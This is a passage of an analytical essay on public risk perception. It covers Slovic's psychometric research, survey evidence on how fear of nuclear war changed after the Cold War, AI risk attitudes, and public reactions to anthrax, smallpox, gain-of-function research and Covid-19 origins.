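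High scores on both scales also affect how people react to accidents. Slovic argued that a small accident in a poorly understood system can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come, and gave reactors and recombinant DNA laboratories as examples. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time but was very expensive for the nuclear industry. DNA research had no accident like it, which may partly explain why the Cambridge dispute did not spread further.

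### Where experts disagreed with the public

*Rating the Risks* compared three groups of lay people with a group of professional risk assessors. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items. Members of a business club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts also rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the lay groups did. The groups were small and the lay people came from around Eugene, Oregon, so the exact ranks matter less than the size of the gap between lay people and experts.

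The experts' risk scores followed the best estimates of annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have treated "risk" and "deaths per year" as the same thing. Lay people's scores followed those estimates only moderately. They knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they were thinking about disastrous years. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year was disastrous, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people and had about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in a given year. That total counted only prompt deaths, so anyone who included later cancers had reason to give a higher figure.

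All four groups gave similar average ratings on the nine qualities. The experts agreed with the public about what nuclear power was like, including that it was dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but their judgements of how risky it was were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. So part of the dispute was about what should count as risk. It is not an arithmetical mistake to think that 10,000 deaths in one day are worse than 10,000 spread over a year, or that it matters whether the victims had a choice.

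In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) reports that surveys in the United States and elsewhere still consistently find people more worried than most radiation experts about nuclear power and nuclear waste, and less worried than those experts about medical X-rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally from the ground.

### Averages, values and trust

The psychometric studies explain differences between hazards much better than differences between people. If half of a sample rates their dread of a hazard at 7, the highest score, and the other half rates it at 1, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had chosen 4. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, had people rate 1,004 sources of risk and found that the nine qualities accounted for 82% of the variation in how risky they seemed. But this was variation in average ratings,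 so it doesn't explain why one person is terrified of nuclear power while a neighbour with the same information is not.

Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that it was meant to explain why reactors frighten people more than X-rays, and that averages are the right thing to study for that purpose. But this focus on averages limits what the scales can show about a divided public. Fischhoff and Fischhoff (2001), in *Publics' Opinions About Biotechnologies*, warned that talk of "the public" and "biotechnology" can oversimplify both. A single point for "DNA technology" hides differences between uses. In the OTA survey, people rated the acceptability of altering genes in the laboratory from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.6 for plant cells and 4.5 for human cells.

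The two factors are also less well supported than the well-known map suggests. Hussain and colleagues found that two components could explain almost 80% of the variation in their ratings, but the first explained nearly all of that. The second was only slightly more important than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness was at least as closely related to the first as to the second. *Public health crisis as a stress test*, which analysed American attitudes to Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, found that the nine measures did not always divide into dread and unknown. The evidence for a general scale from mundane to terrifying is therefore stronger than that for a separate scale of the unknown.

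Other critics think the studies leave out values. In the OTA survey, 24% of respondents who had heard of using DNA manipulation to create hybrid plants and animals considered it morally wrong, and 26% of those who had heard of ordinary crossbreeding considered that wrong. Farmers have crossbred plants and animals for thousands of years, so novelty can't explain the objection. The OTA traced it partly to religion and a belief that people should not meddle with nature. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg similarly argued in 1998 that attitudes and moral values influenced how people saw the risk of nuclear waste more than knowledge did.

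Trust also matters. The OTA found that most people would believe environmental groups over federal agencies if the two disagreed about a risk. Slovic himself came to put more weight on trust, and his 2012 article lists trust in those who manage a hazard among the conditions for accepting it. Trust could help explain why people accept radiation from a hospital more readily than radiation from a power company. Measures of trust and values can be added to the original nine qualities, so these objections show that the psychometric account is incomplete but don't overturn it.

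### Where AI fits

AI was not on the lists of the 1970s and 1980s, and most recent studies of attitudes to AI use the theory without repeating the original comparison. For instance, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) starts from the premise that AI is typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. It then sorts people in a large American probability sample into groups according to the risks and benefits they see in AI, which partly addresses the complaint about averages. Hussain and colleagues included both AI and nuclear energy among the 1,004 risks they studied, but their paper is mainly about predicting how risky things seem in general.

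*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the older comparison of experts and lay people. In this German study, 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a set of 71, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". They judged how likely, risky and beneficial each scenario was and how good or bad it was overall, but did not rate dread or the unknown. The experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, saw less risk and more benefit in them, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The two groups had similar views of AI in medical diagnosis and its use by criminals, but differed widely on AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions. Most of the scenarios concern AI's effects on ordinary life,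 so the study provides little evidence of how either group would compare AI with nuclear war.

On this evidence, AI looks more like early genetic engineering than like nuclear weapons, though the comparison rests mostly on argument. AI is new, specialists do not fully understand it, and the worst harms people fear from it have not happened, whereas the public first heard of nuclear weapons after one had destroyed a city. As with recombinant DNA, some of the loudest warnings about AI have come from people who work on it, and the public expects benefits as well as dangers.

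AI's dread score probably depends on what respondents have in mind. A tool that writes emails is hardly dreadful, but a system that escapes human control would be catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable, much like nuclear war. If a survey uses only the words "artificial intelligence", its score averages ratings of both.

Public perception of AI could also change because many people now use it, whereas few people in 1976 had ever handled an engineered bacterium containing recombinant DNA. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) identifies familiarity as one of the main influences on how risky people think AI is, along with trust and privacy. Everyday use could make AI seem less unknown without making a loss of control seem less terrible. People who fear that outcome would then see AI much as Slovic's respondents saw nuclear war, as familiar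 but dreadful.

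## 1991 to 2021: why nuclear war came to seem less alarming

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Americans and Britons lost the enemy they had expected to fight in a nuclear war. *Americans largely support using nukes, even against civilians*, a 2017 research guide for reporters from The Journalist's Resource, opened with the claim that Americans had "lived without the fear of nuclear war for decades".

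The claim that nuclear war came to seem less alarming could mean that people now think it is less likely or would be less deadly, that they think about it less often, or that they object less to a government, including their own, using the weapons. Americans did come to see nuclear war as less likely as the Cold War ended, and they probably thought about it less afterwards. But there is little sign that people came to see it as less deadly, and Americans now approve less of the atomic bombing of Japan than they did in 1945.

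### Less likely or less deadly

The best evidence on the perceived likelihood of nuclear war comes from the last years of the Cold War. In the polls that Powell gathered, the average share of Americans who considered nuclear war likely or inevitable fell by almost half between 1982 and 1991. Kause and colleagues found that most studies since then have been one-offs, so it is hard to tell whether expectations kept falling, levelled off or rose.

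Two British polls about human extinction are more useful for measuring how deadly people think these risks are. YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most…* (2016) reports the earlier poll, and YouGov (2022) surveyed 1,747 adults for the later one.

| Likely cause of extinction | 2016 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% |
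| A pandemic | 27% | 30% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 26% | 25% |

Nuclear war came first both times, and its share rose, but in 2022 it led climate change by only one point, which is well within sampling error. YouGov ran the 2022 poll on 21–23 January, while Russia was building up forces near Ukraine, so the crisis may account for some of the rise.

Few of the people who chose nuclear war could have expected it to end humanity soon. In 2022, only 9% of respondents thought an extinction event of any kind was at least somewhat likely in their lifetime, so at least 34% of the sample chose nuclear war without thinking one likely. In 2016, only 2% thought humans would die out within 100 years.

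In another question in the 2022 poll, YouGov asked whether extinction was more likely to result from technology, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or from an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid. Environmental causes got 51% and technology got 27%. Nuclear war could still be the most popular single answer in the ranking because the longer list split the environmental vote between climate change, asteroids, volcanoes, solar flares and the death of the bees.

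Neither poll included a question about how many people a nuclear war would kill, but people who had come to see it as a limited disaster would have had little reason to pick it as a likely cause of extinction. Britons still took nuclear war seriously in practical terms. About three-quarters thought in 2016 that the government should have contingency plans for one, and 79% did in 2022.

### Gallup's ratings of foreign threats

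Gallup has asked Americans about threats to the "vital interests" of the United States since 2004. Interviewers read out a list, and respondents rate each item as a critical threat over the next ten years, an important but not critical threat, or not an important threat. They can rate any number of items as critical.

Gallup's *Terrorism, Nuclear Weapons, China Viewed as Top U.S. Threats* (2022) covers the last survey before Russia invaded Ukraine, and Gallup's *Cyberterrorism, Iran's Nuclear Gains Concern Americans Most* (2024) covers one from two years later. The peak figures for the two nuclear programmes and for terrorism come from Younis's *In U.S., Cyberdisruption Most Critical Threat*.

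| Rated a critical threat | Peak | February 2022 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's development of nuclear weapons | 83% (2013) | 78% | 73% |
| Iran's development of nuclear weapons | 83% (2013) | 76% | 77% |
| International terrorism | 84% (2015) | 71% | 71% |
| Global warming or climate change | 58% (2021) | 55% | 49% |

Concern about the two nuclear programmes has fallen slightly since 2013, but about three-quarters of Americans still call each of them critical. This suggests that Americans still worry about nuclear weapons, though not necessarily about nuclear war. Someone might rate Iran's programme as critical because it could threaten Israel or set off an arms race in the Middle East, without fearing a nuclear attack on the United States.

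The published lists have no item for a nuclear war with Russia. The closest is Russia's military power, which 59% rated as critical in February 2022. Americans were more than twice as likely to give it that rating in 2024 as in 2004. During these years, Americans seem to have worried mostly about a hostile state with a few nuclear bombs, whereas their parents had feared a superpower with tens of thousands.

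### How often people thought about it

Even in the early 1980s, nuclear war rarely came first when pollsters asked Americans to name the country's main problem, so its prominence had less room to fall than people might assume. The evidence that it did fall is mostly indirect. In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) asked 3,000 people, half in Britain and half in the United States, what they knew about nuclear winter and where they had learned it. In Britain, 5.4% said they had a good understanding from the debates of the 1980s and 3.2% from recent media or culture. In the United States, the figures were 9.1% and 7.5%.

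The differences are small but surprising. Forty years had passed since those debates, many respondents were too young to remember them, and the survey took place eleven months into a war in which Russia had made nuclear threats. If people had kept hearing about the effects of nuclear war as often as they did in 1983, far more respondents should have cited recent sources than older ones.

### Whether Americans would approve of a nuclear strike

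In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the decision to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). *Moral Character or Character of War?* includes another poll from the time, which offered several alternatives. Only 5% of respondents thought the United States should not have used any atomic bombs, while 23% wished it had quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender. By 2015, the share of Americans who considered the bombing "the right thing to do" had dropped to 46%. On this measure, Americans have become less accepting of the use of nuclear weapons.

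Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth College suspected that such polls were misleading. Disapproving of a bombing is easy seventy years later, but in 1945 the alternative seemed to be an invasion that would kill many American soldiers. In an earlier experiment with Daryl Press, they had studied the nuclear taboo, the norm that nuclear weapons must not be used, whatever their military value. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found in *Atomic Aversion* that Americans had only a weak aversion to using the weapons. Although a taboo should rule out such calculations, respondents' views depended largely on how useful the weapons would be militarily.

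*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) then recreated the 1945 choice between invading Japan and dropping the atomic bomb. In July 2015, a representative sample of 780 Americans read a news story in which Iran responds to American sanctions by attacking a US warship, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to capture Tehran, which would kill 20,000 Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war. There were three versions of the bombing: a nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that kills 2 million, and a conventional attack that kills 100,000.

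*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from Sagan's research centre, CISAC, reports that 60% of respondents approved of the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people, and 60% approved of the one that would kill 2 million. 67% supported the conventional attack, which would also kill 100,000. Most supporters wrote that they wanted to save American lives or end the war quickly. Among opponents of the attacks that would kill 100,000, moral objections to the nuclear and conventional versions did not differ significantly. They apparently objected mainly to the killing of civilians, and the type of bomb made little difference.

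Some of the 60% who approved of the strike would not have chosen it themselves. When respondents had to choose, 52.3% preferred the ground war to killing 2 million civilians, The Journalist's Resource reports, so roughly 12% must have approved of that strike without preferring it. Sagan and Valentino also offered a diplomatic settlement that would remove Iran's supreme leader from political power without prosecuting him. About as many people chose it as chose the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000.

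Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated part of the experiment without forcing people to choose between the ground war and the attack on the city. After reading the story, some respondents answered an open question about what the country should do. Most of them rejected both options and suggested negotiating, withdrawing or bombing military targets. Over 80% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of an attack.

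The order of the questions also mattered. UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, reports that people were much less likely to support the strike if the researchers first asked them to think about law and ethics. In a companion paper, the two researchers found that people who had already considered the bombing scenario were much more likely to call bombing civilians legal. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) separately objected that invented stories leave out real political stakes, and built their own experiment around Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons in the 2016 election campaign.

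Carpenter and Montgomery's open question is probably the better measure of what Americans want. But a wartime president would announce a strike without consulting the public first, and would defend it as the only way to save American troops. Sagan and Valentino's approval question comes closer to measuring how the public would react to that.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed replication. In autumn 2024, the researchers gave 2,957 Americans versions of the Iranian scenario that varied the number of American soldiers who would die in the ground war. When the scenario did not mention troop deaths, 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Support was above 20% when 100 soldiers would die and reached 50% at 40,000. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9% over the same range.

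Whether the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranians or 2 million made little difference to respondents until 8,000 soldiers were at risk. Slovic and colleagues attribute this partly to psychic numbing. Among respondents who had first seen only the larger strike, overall support for using a nuclear weapon rose when they saw the two strikes side by side and could choose the smaller one.

Support for a strike seems to have been lower in 2024 than in 2015. In 2015, 47.7% of respondents preferred killing 2 million Iranians to losing 20,000 soldiers. In 2024, only 35.9% did, even when the alternative was losing 40,000 soldiers. The comparison is rough because the 2024 respondents were paid online volunteers, most of them well educated, with about equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

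People also seem to care whether the target can hit back. A researcher writing in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes later experiments in the United States and India in which none of the targets had nuclear weapons. Between 37% and 54% of participants supported nuclear use even when another country was responsible for it.

Ingram's survey used a nuclear-armed target. In its scenario, Russia explodes three nuclear bombs, each about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, in mostly rural parts of Ukraine. In both Britain and the United States, fewer than one in five respondents supported a nuclear strike on Russia in response, and fewer than one in twenty supported it strongly. A major push for global sanctions was favoured by 84% of the British respondents and 78% of the Americans. No American or British soldiers were at risk in this scenario, so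 it isn't directly comparable with the Iranian one. Still, a moral rule against nuclear weapons should protect Iranian cities at least as well as it protects Russia, so the lower support for striking Russia suggests that much of the public's restraint comes from fear of retaliation.

These experiments can't show whether people mind nuclear use less than they did during the Cold War, because they were all done well after it ended. They do suggest that the taboo is weaker among the public than the word "taboo" implies, and polls from 1945 suggest that it was even weaker then.

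### The end of the Cold War and the cuts in warheads

The most obvious reason people might consider nuclear war less likely is that the two main nuclear powers stopped being open enemies. That would fit the 1950s, when Americans' expectations of war followed the two governments' behaviour and hardly responded to the hydrogen bomb.

The fall in the number of warheads is a less convincing explanation. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and the total at the start of 2026 at 12,187, which is 83% lower. Most of the reduction took place in the 1990s. But the average in Powell's polls was highest in 1982, four years before the arsenals peaked, and had nearly halved by 1991, before most of the cuts. Disarmament therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have helped keep fear low.

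The total number of warheads may reassure some people more than it should. Of the 12,187 warheads, about 9,745 are in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired and waiting to be dismantled. About 3,912 are on missiles or at bomber bases, nearly twice as many as in the largest war examined in the National Academies' study of environmental effects. Around 2,100 are ready for use at short notice.

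The total number of nuclear weapons in the world is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. The number available for use is rising, and L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports an increase of 141 in a year.

### Decades without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Americans who in 1951 expected another world war within five years were wrong, and later generations probably learned something from that. How much they should have learned depends on how high they thought the risk was to begin with.

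If the chance of a nuclear war had been 10% in each of the 76 years from 1946 to 2021, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been 0.9⁷⁶, or about 0.03%. At a constant 5% a year it would have been about 2%, and at 1% a year about 47%. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year and fairly strong evidence against 5%, but only weak evidence against 1%. Even at 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

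If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples (the availability heuristic), nuclear war would have seemed unlikely by 2021, when few could remember any use of nuclear weapons in war. They may have assumed that it wouldn't happen because it hadn't yet, but the record does not justify that inference.

Habituation could have had a similar effect, since people tend to react less to a danger after living with it for years without coming to harm. But habituation alone can't explain the history of nuclear fear. Americans had lived with the bomb for nearly four decades by the early 1980s, yet worry about nuclear war rose sharply then as US-Soviet relations deteriorated.

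### The loss of living memory

If habituation were the main cause, the oldest people should be the least worried about nuclear war, because they have lived with the threat the longest. A popular alternative explanation is that people who practised hiding under school desks or watched *The Day After* still fear nuclear war, and concern declines as younger people who never experienced the Cold War replace them. In that case, the oldest people should be the most worried.

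In YouGov's American poll of August 2025, 61% of people aged 18 to 29 picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 54% of those aged 30 to 44, 50% of those aged 45 to 64 and 56% of those aged 65 and over. Everyone in the youngest group was born after the Soviet Union broke up. Those aged 45 to 64, who were the least likely to pick nuclear war, were children or young adults in 1983.

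The five-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is too small to show that young Americans fear nuclear war more. Its margin of error is about 12 points, given 293 people in one group and 216 in the other and the same adjustment for weighting as in the full sample. But the memory explanation requires older people to be clearly more fearful, and they weren't. The youngest group didn't simply tick more boxes either, since both groups averaged about 2.3 choices among those who gave an answer.

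In Britain in January 2022, the figure did rise with age, from 40% among 18-to-24-year-olds to 46% among those aged 65 and over. This fits the memory explanation, but the groups were again too small to rule out chance.

The American poll also came more than three years after Russia invaded Ukraine, which had given younger people a nuclear scare of their own. A memory gap may have existed in, say, 2010 and closed since. The question also measures only how people rank the causes, so older people might rank nuclear war no higher than younger people do and still dread it more.

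Sagan and Valentino's experiment also doesn't support the memory explanation. Support for the air strikes was 70.5% among people aged 60 and over, all of whom had been alive during the Cuban missile crisis, and 51.6% among younger people. This fits poorly with the idea that memories of the Cold War sustain the taboo, though it doesn't prove that they make people more hawkish, because age is correlated with many other things, including politics. Approval of the bombing of Hiroshima also fell as the generation that remembered the Second World War died out.

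### Competition from other threats

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans worried about terrorism, and later also about climate change and Covid-19. According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, concern about one threat falls as concern about others rises, so these newer threats may have reduced concern about nuclear war.

Some of Gallup's figures fit this hypothesis. Between 2013 and 2022, the share of Americans who considered China's military power a critical threat rose from 51% to 67%, while the share who said the same of the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes fell by five and seven points respectively. But other figures in the same series fit it poorly. Concern about infectious disease rose from 63% in 2016 to 72% in 2021, during the pandemic, and concern about climate change also rose over that period, from 50% to 58%. Concern about terrorism and the two nuclear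 programmes peaked within two years of each other and then declined together, although under the hypothesis, rising fear of terrorism should have reduced concern about the programmes. A simpler explanation for all these changes is that people were responding to events in each area separately.

The British extinction polls are a stricter test because respondents could choose only a few causes, so choosing one threat left fewer choices for others. Between 2016 and 2022, climate change gained 11 points and pandemics gained three, but nuclear war also gained five.

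In the 2025 American poll, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change (56% against 12%), but almost equally likely to pick nuclear war (56% against 55%). If worrying about the climate left people less able to worry about nuclear war, Democrats should have been noticeably less likely to pick it. This evidence against the hypothesis is only suggestive, because the poll compares different people at one time and the hypothesis is about how the same people change.

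Other threats may still have led people to think about nuclear war less often, without changing how bad they believed it would be. A respondent can call ten threats critical in a telephone interview, but nobody can think about all ten at once, and a newspaper can't fit them all on its front page.

### Ignorance of nuclear winter

Ingram suspected that people underestimate nuclear war because they picture blast and radiation but not the famine that might follow. Only 1.6% of his British respondents and 5.2% of the Americans said they had a good understanding of nuclear winter from recent academic research.

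Ingram also tested whether the information would change people's minds. Half of the respondents in each country looked at two graphics about nuclear winter for a minute before reading the story about Russia and Ukraine, while the other half read only the story. The graphics used the estimate of five billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia, and he told respondents that scientists disagreed about the scale.

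In Britain, 157 of the 750 people who had not seen the graphics supported a nuclear strike on Russia, compared with 135 of the 750 who had. In the United States, the numbers were 158 and 131. Ingram describes the reductions as 13% and 16%, but they are only about three and four percentage points. He treats both as statistically significant, although on a standard two-sided test only the two countries' combined result, a fall from 21.0% to 17.7%, reaches the usual 95% threshold. The larger effects he reports for particular parties are based on small numbers, such as 27 Conservative voters against 38.

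A minute of information therefore appears to make people slightly less willing to retaliate, but this is weak evidence that ignorance made nuclear war less alarming after 1991. Nuclear winter came to public attention only in the early 1980s, and by then many Americans already expected to die from the immediate effects of a nuclear war. In 2022, Britons ranked nuclear war first among the causes of extinction, even though few of them seem to have known much about nuclear winter, the process most likely to kill people far from the fighting. Most specialists, who know about it, doubt that a nuclear war would end humanity.

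Ignorance of nuclear winter probably matters more for what people think would happen to countries that stay out of the war. Ingram told the University of Cambridge that nuclear winter had become "predominantly a lingering cultural memory". Someone who remembers it only as a scare from the 1980s could easily believe that a war between India and Pakistan would harm only those two countries.

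## 2001 to 2026: biological threats, from the anthrax letters to engineered pandemics

In the 1970s and 1980s, Americans pictured engineered organisms escaping from a laboratory or a field. In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they saw somebody use a disease as a weapon, when letters containing anthrax spores reached news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Anthrax does not normally spread from one person to another. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a US Army scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines, though he died before any trial.

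### Worry about anthrax

The most detailed polls came from a Harvard team led by Robert Blendon. For *Public Response to the Anthrax Threats* (2001), Blendon, Benson and colleagues surveyed 1,015 adults by telephone between 24 and 28 October. Only 14% thought that they or a close relative were likely to contract anthrax in the next 12 months, compared with 73% for flu, 50% for injury in a fall and 41% for injury in a car accident. Even 14% was far too high, since the letters infected 22 people in a country of about 285 million.

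The level of worry depended on the question. When Blendon's team asked about contracting anthrax "from opening your mail at home or at work", 25% were very or somewhat worried. Gallup's *Concern About Anthrax Exposure Remains Low* reports answers to a broader question, about whether the respondent or a family member would be "exposed to anthrax". In three polls between 19 October and 27 November, 33% or 34% were worried, with at most 10% very worried. The results did not visibly change in the last poll, which followed the death of a woman in Connecticut.

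People closer to the attacks worried more. In Blendon's survey, 56% of people in postal workers' households feared catching anthrax from the mail. Only about 3% of the sample, roughly 30 people, lived in such households, so the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The gap between these households and everyone else is probably real, though. Gallup found little difference between the East, where most of the incidents took place, and other regions. But a second Harvard study, *The Impact of Anthrax Incidents in Three Metropolitan Areas* (Blendon, Benson and colleagues, 2001), found that the letters especially affected worry and behaviour around Washington and around Trenton and Princeton in New Jersey.

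Most people took the news calmly. Although 57% had taken at least one precaution, such as opening mail carefully, only 13% had taken three or more, and 44% thought the media were overestimating the threat. Pew Research Center found that 52% were at least somewhat worried about becoming victims of terrorism, a share that did not rise when news of the anthrax broke. The share who felt depressed fell from 42% in early October to 29% on the weekend after the first reports from NBC, one of the targets.

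Over the following weeks, people came to see anthrax as deadlier but less likely to affect them. In October, 78% thought they would probably survive inhaled anthrax with treatment, but only 57% did in November and December, when the question was worded slightly differently. Over the same period, the share who expected to catch anthrax, or to see a close relative catch it, fell from 14% to 9%.

### Smallpox and the vaccine

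Officials and the press then turned to smallpox, which is contagious and had killed about three in ten people who caught it. The last natural case was in 1977, but a year later the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. American officials feared that Iraq or a terrorist group had kept some of the virus, and they debated whether to offer the old vaccine to the whole country.

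Blendon, Benson and colleagues reported in *Public Attitudes About the Threat of a Smallpox Attack* (2002) that 43% of Americans were worried in May 2002 that terrorists might use smallpox, down from 53% in an Associated Press poll the previous November. Only 8% thought that they or a close relative were likely to catch it within a year. Researchers who ask only about personal danger will therefore miss much of the public's concern about biological weapons.

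As war with Iraq approached, the team asked a new question about a smallpox attack in the United States within 12 months. *Public Attitudes, Beliefs and Knowledge About Smallpox* (Blendon, Benson and colleagues, 2002) found that 51% of respondents were concerned about such an attack and 64% thought one was likely if the United States took military action against Iraq. The invasion began in March 2003, and no smallpox attack followed.

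Between October and December 2002, the same survey asked 1,006 adults whether they would get the vaccine and then whether various pieces of news would change their minds.

| News | Would get the vaccine |
|---|---|
| Smallpox cases in their own community | 88% |
| Smallpox cases in the United States | 75% |
| Their own doctor and most others were getting the vaccine | 73% |
| No further news | 61% |
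| One in a million people die from the vaccine | 51% |
| Some people had died from the vaccine | 33% |
| Their own doctor and many others refused it as too risky | 21% |

Interviewers gave the encouraging news only to people who had said no and the discouraging news only to people who had said yes, so each item could move the total in only one direction. Even so, far more people would accept a vaccine that kills one person in a million than one that has killed "some people", although the second could be just as safe. The 1986 survey of attitudes to genetic engineering found the same dislike of risks stated without a number.

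Many people also had false beliefs about smallpox. Three in ten thought there had been cases in the United States in the past five years, and 78% believed doctors had a treatment that could prevent death or other serious harm once someone fell ill. People's stated willingness to be vaccinated did not translate into behaviour either. When the government offered the vaccine to health workers in 2003, fewer than a tenth of those it had planned to vaccinate had accepted by June.

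### Altered bird flu

The next dispute was over viruses that scientists had made more dangerous. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The virus had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, nearly all of them from birds. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. According to *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern (GOFROC)*, some scientists thought such experiments too dangerous to conduct while others thought them essential to prepare for a pandemic, and they never settled the argument.

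"Gain of function" is a loose term for research that gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2014 the White House halted funding for such research on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses while it reviewed the risks. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) describes the review, for which the authors' company assessed the risks and benefits. Funding resumed at the end of 2017. *Gain-of-Function Research* explains that one of the bodies advising on the review wanted accidents considered separately from crime and terrorism, because a laboratory can be careful with its equipment and still employ someone who wants to steal a virus.

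Pollsters seem to have paid little attention to the bird flu dispute at the time. After Covid-19 revived the argument, a Hill-HarrisX poll asked registered voters whether research on viruses should continue in search of cures, "even if they might create more deadly mutations", or stop, even if vaccines and cures came more slowly. The Hill's *Poll: Majority of voters support gain of function virus research* reported that 67% would continue and 33% would stop. Both options mentioned cures, which not every such experiment is meant to produce, so the question probably made the research look more attractive than a neutral description would have. Many respondents may also have been new to the issue. As late as May 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026) found that 38% of likely voters were very or somewhat familiar with gain-of-function research and 55% were not.

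### What Covid-19 did to the ranking

Covid-19 hardly changed the share of Britons who considered a pandemic a likely cause of human extinction. The share rose from 27% in 2016 to 30% in January 2022, which YouGov said was within the margin of error. In the 2022 poll, a pandemic ranked third, behind nuclear war and climate change.

Covid-19 had a clearer effect on what people wanted from government. Support for a realistic contingency plan for a pandemic rose by 11 points to 84%, the highest for any threat on the list. This makes sense if people learned from Covid-19 that pandemics happen and governments handle them badly, but that humanity survives them. When YouGov asked people whether the response to Covid-19 had changed their confidence in humanity surviving an extinction threat, 45% said it had not, 25% said they had become less confident and 19% said they had become more confident.

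Older people were much more likely to pick a pandemic. In YouGov's tables, the share rose from 18% among 18-to-24-year-olds to 38% among those aged 65 and over, a difference too large to be due to chance. This may be because Covid-19 had been far more dangerous for older people, but they may also have chosen pandemics more often before 2020.

Concern about the next pandemic then faded in the richer countries. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries, who were asked about 32 risks to their own country. It combines their answers on the overall size of each risk, its likely damage, how soon it might arrive, whether it is growing and how prepared the country is. In the G7 countries, "a future pandemic" fell 18 places in the ranking between 2021 and November 2025. The use of biological weapons fell seven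 places, the use of nuclear weapons did not move, and "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence" rose 12.

A fall of 18 places is hard to explain by the growth of other risks alone. The first survey took place during the pandemic, so the later figures may be a return to normal. In Brazil, China, India and South Africa, a future pandemic fell only seven places. Chinese respondents still ranked it third, although the survey's publishers warn that people in autocracies may not answer freely.

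### Whether the virus came from a laboratory

Covid-19 first appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a major laboratory for research on bat coronaviruses. In March 2020, 29% of Americans told Pew that the virus had been made in a laboratory. In a poll that Blendon designed in 2021, 52% said it had come from a laboratory and 28% from an infected animal. The two questions differ, however. Someone who believed that a laboratory had collected a natural virus from bats and let it escape could say no to the first and yes to the second.

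Pollsters also disagreed about how far the issue divided the parties. Morning Consult, which likewise found in June 2021 that more adults believed in a laboratory origin than an animal one, called opinion "highly polarized". In Blendon's poll, 59% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats chose the laboratory, and he remarked that so small a gap was unusual. *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory*, an account of a YouGov poll by the conservative group America's New Majority Project, reported a much larger gap, with 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thinking it definitely or probably true that the virus began in a laboratory in China.

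The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. The commentary *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* argued in 2023 that an animal origin and a research accident were both plausible. In 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group found stronger evidence for an animal origin, while the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely.

Between half and two-thirds of Americans apparently think that COVID-19, which killed more than a million people in the United States, came from a laboratory. For the study of public fear, this belief matters more than whether it is correct. People who hold it have reason to think that a laboratory pandemic has already happened, but these polls did not ask how likely they thought another one was.

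### What "a pandemic" covers

YouGov's extinction polls listed only "a pandemic" and did not distinguish natural pandemics from engineered ones, so the share of Britons who had an engineered one in mind in 2022 could be anywhere from zero to 30%. The distinction matters for policy because better hygiene at animal markets will not prevent a laboratory accident or a terrorist attack.

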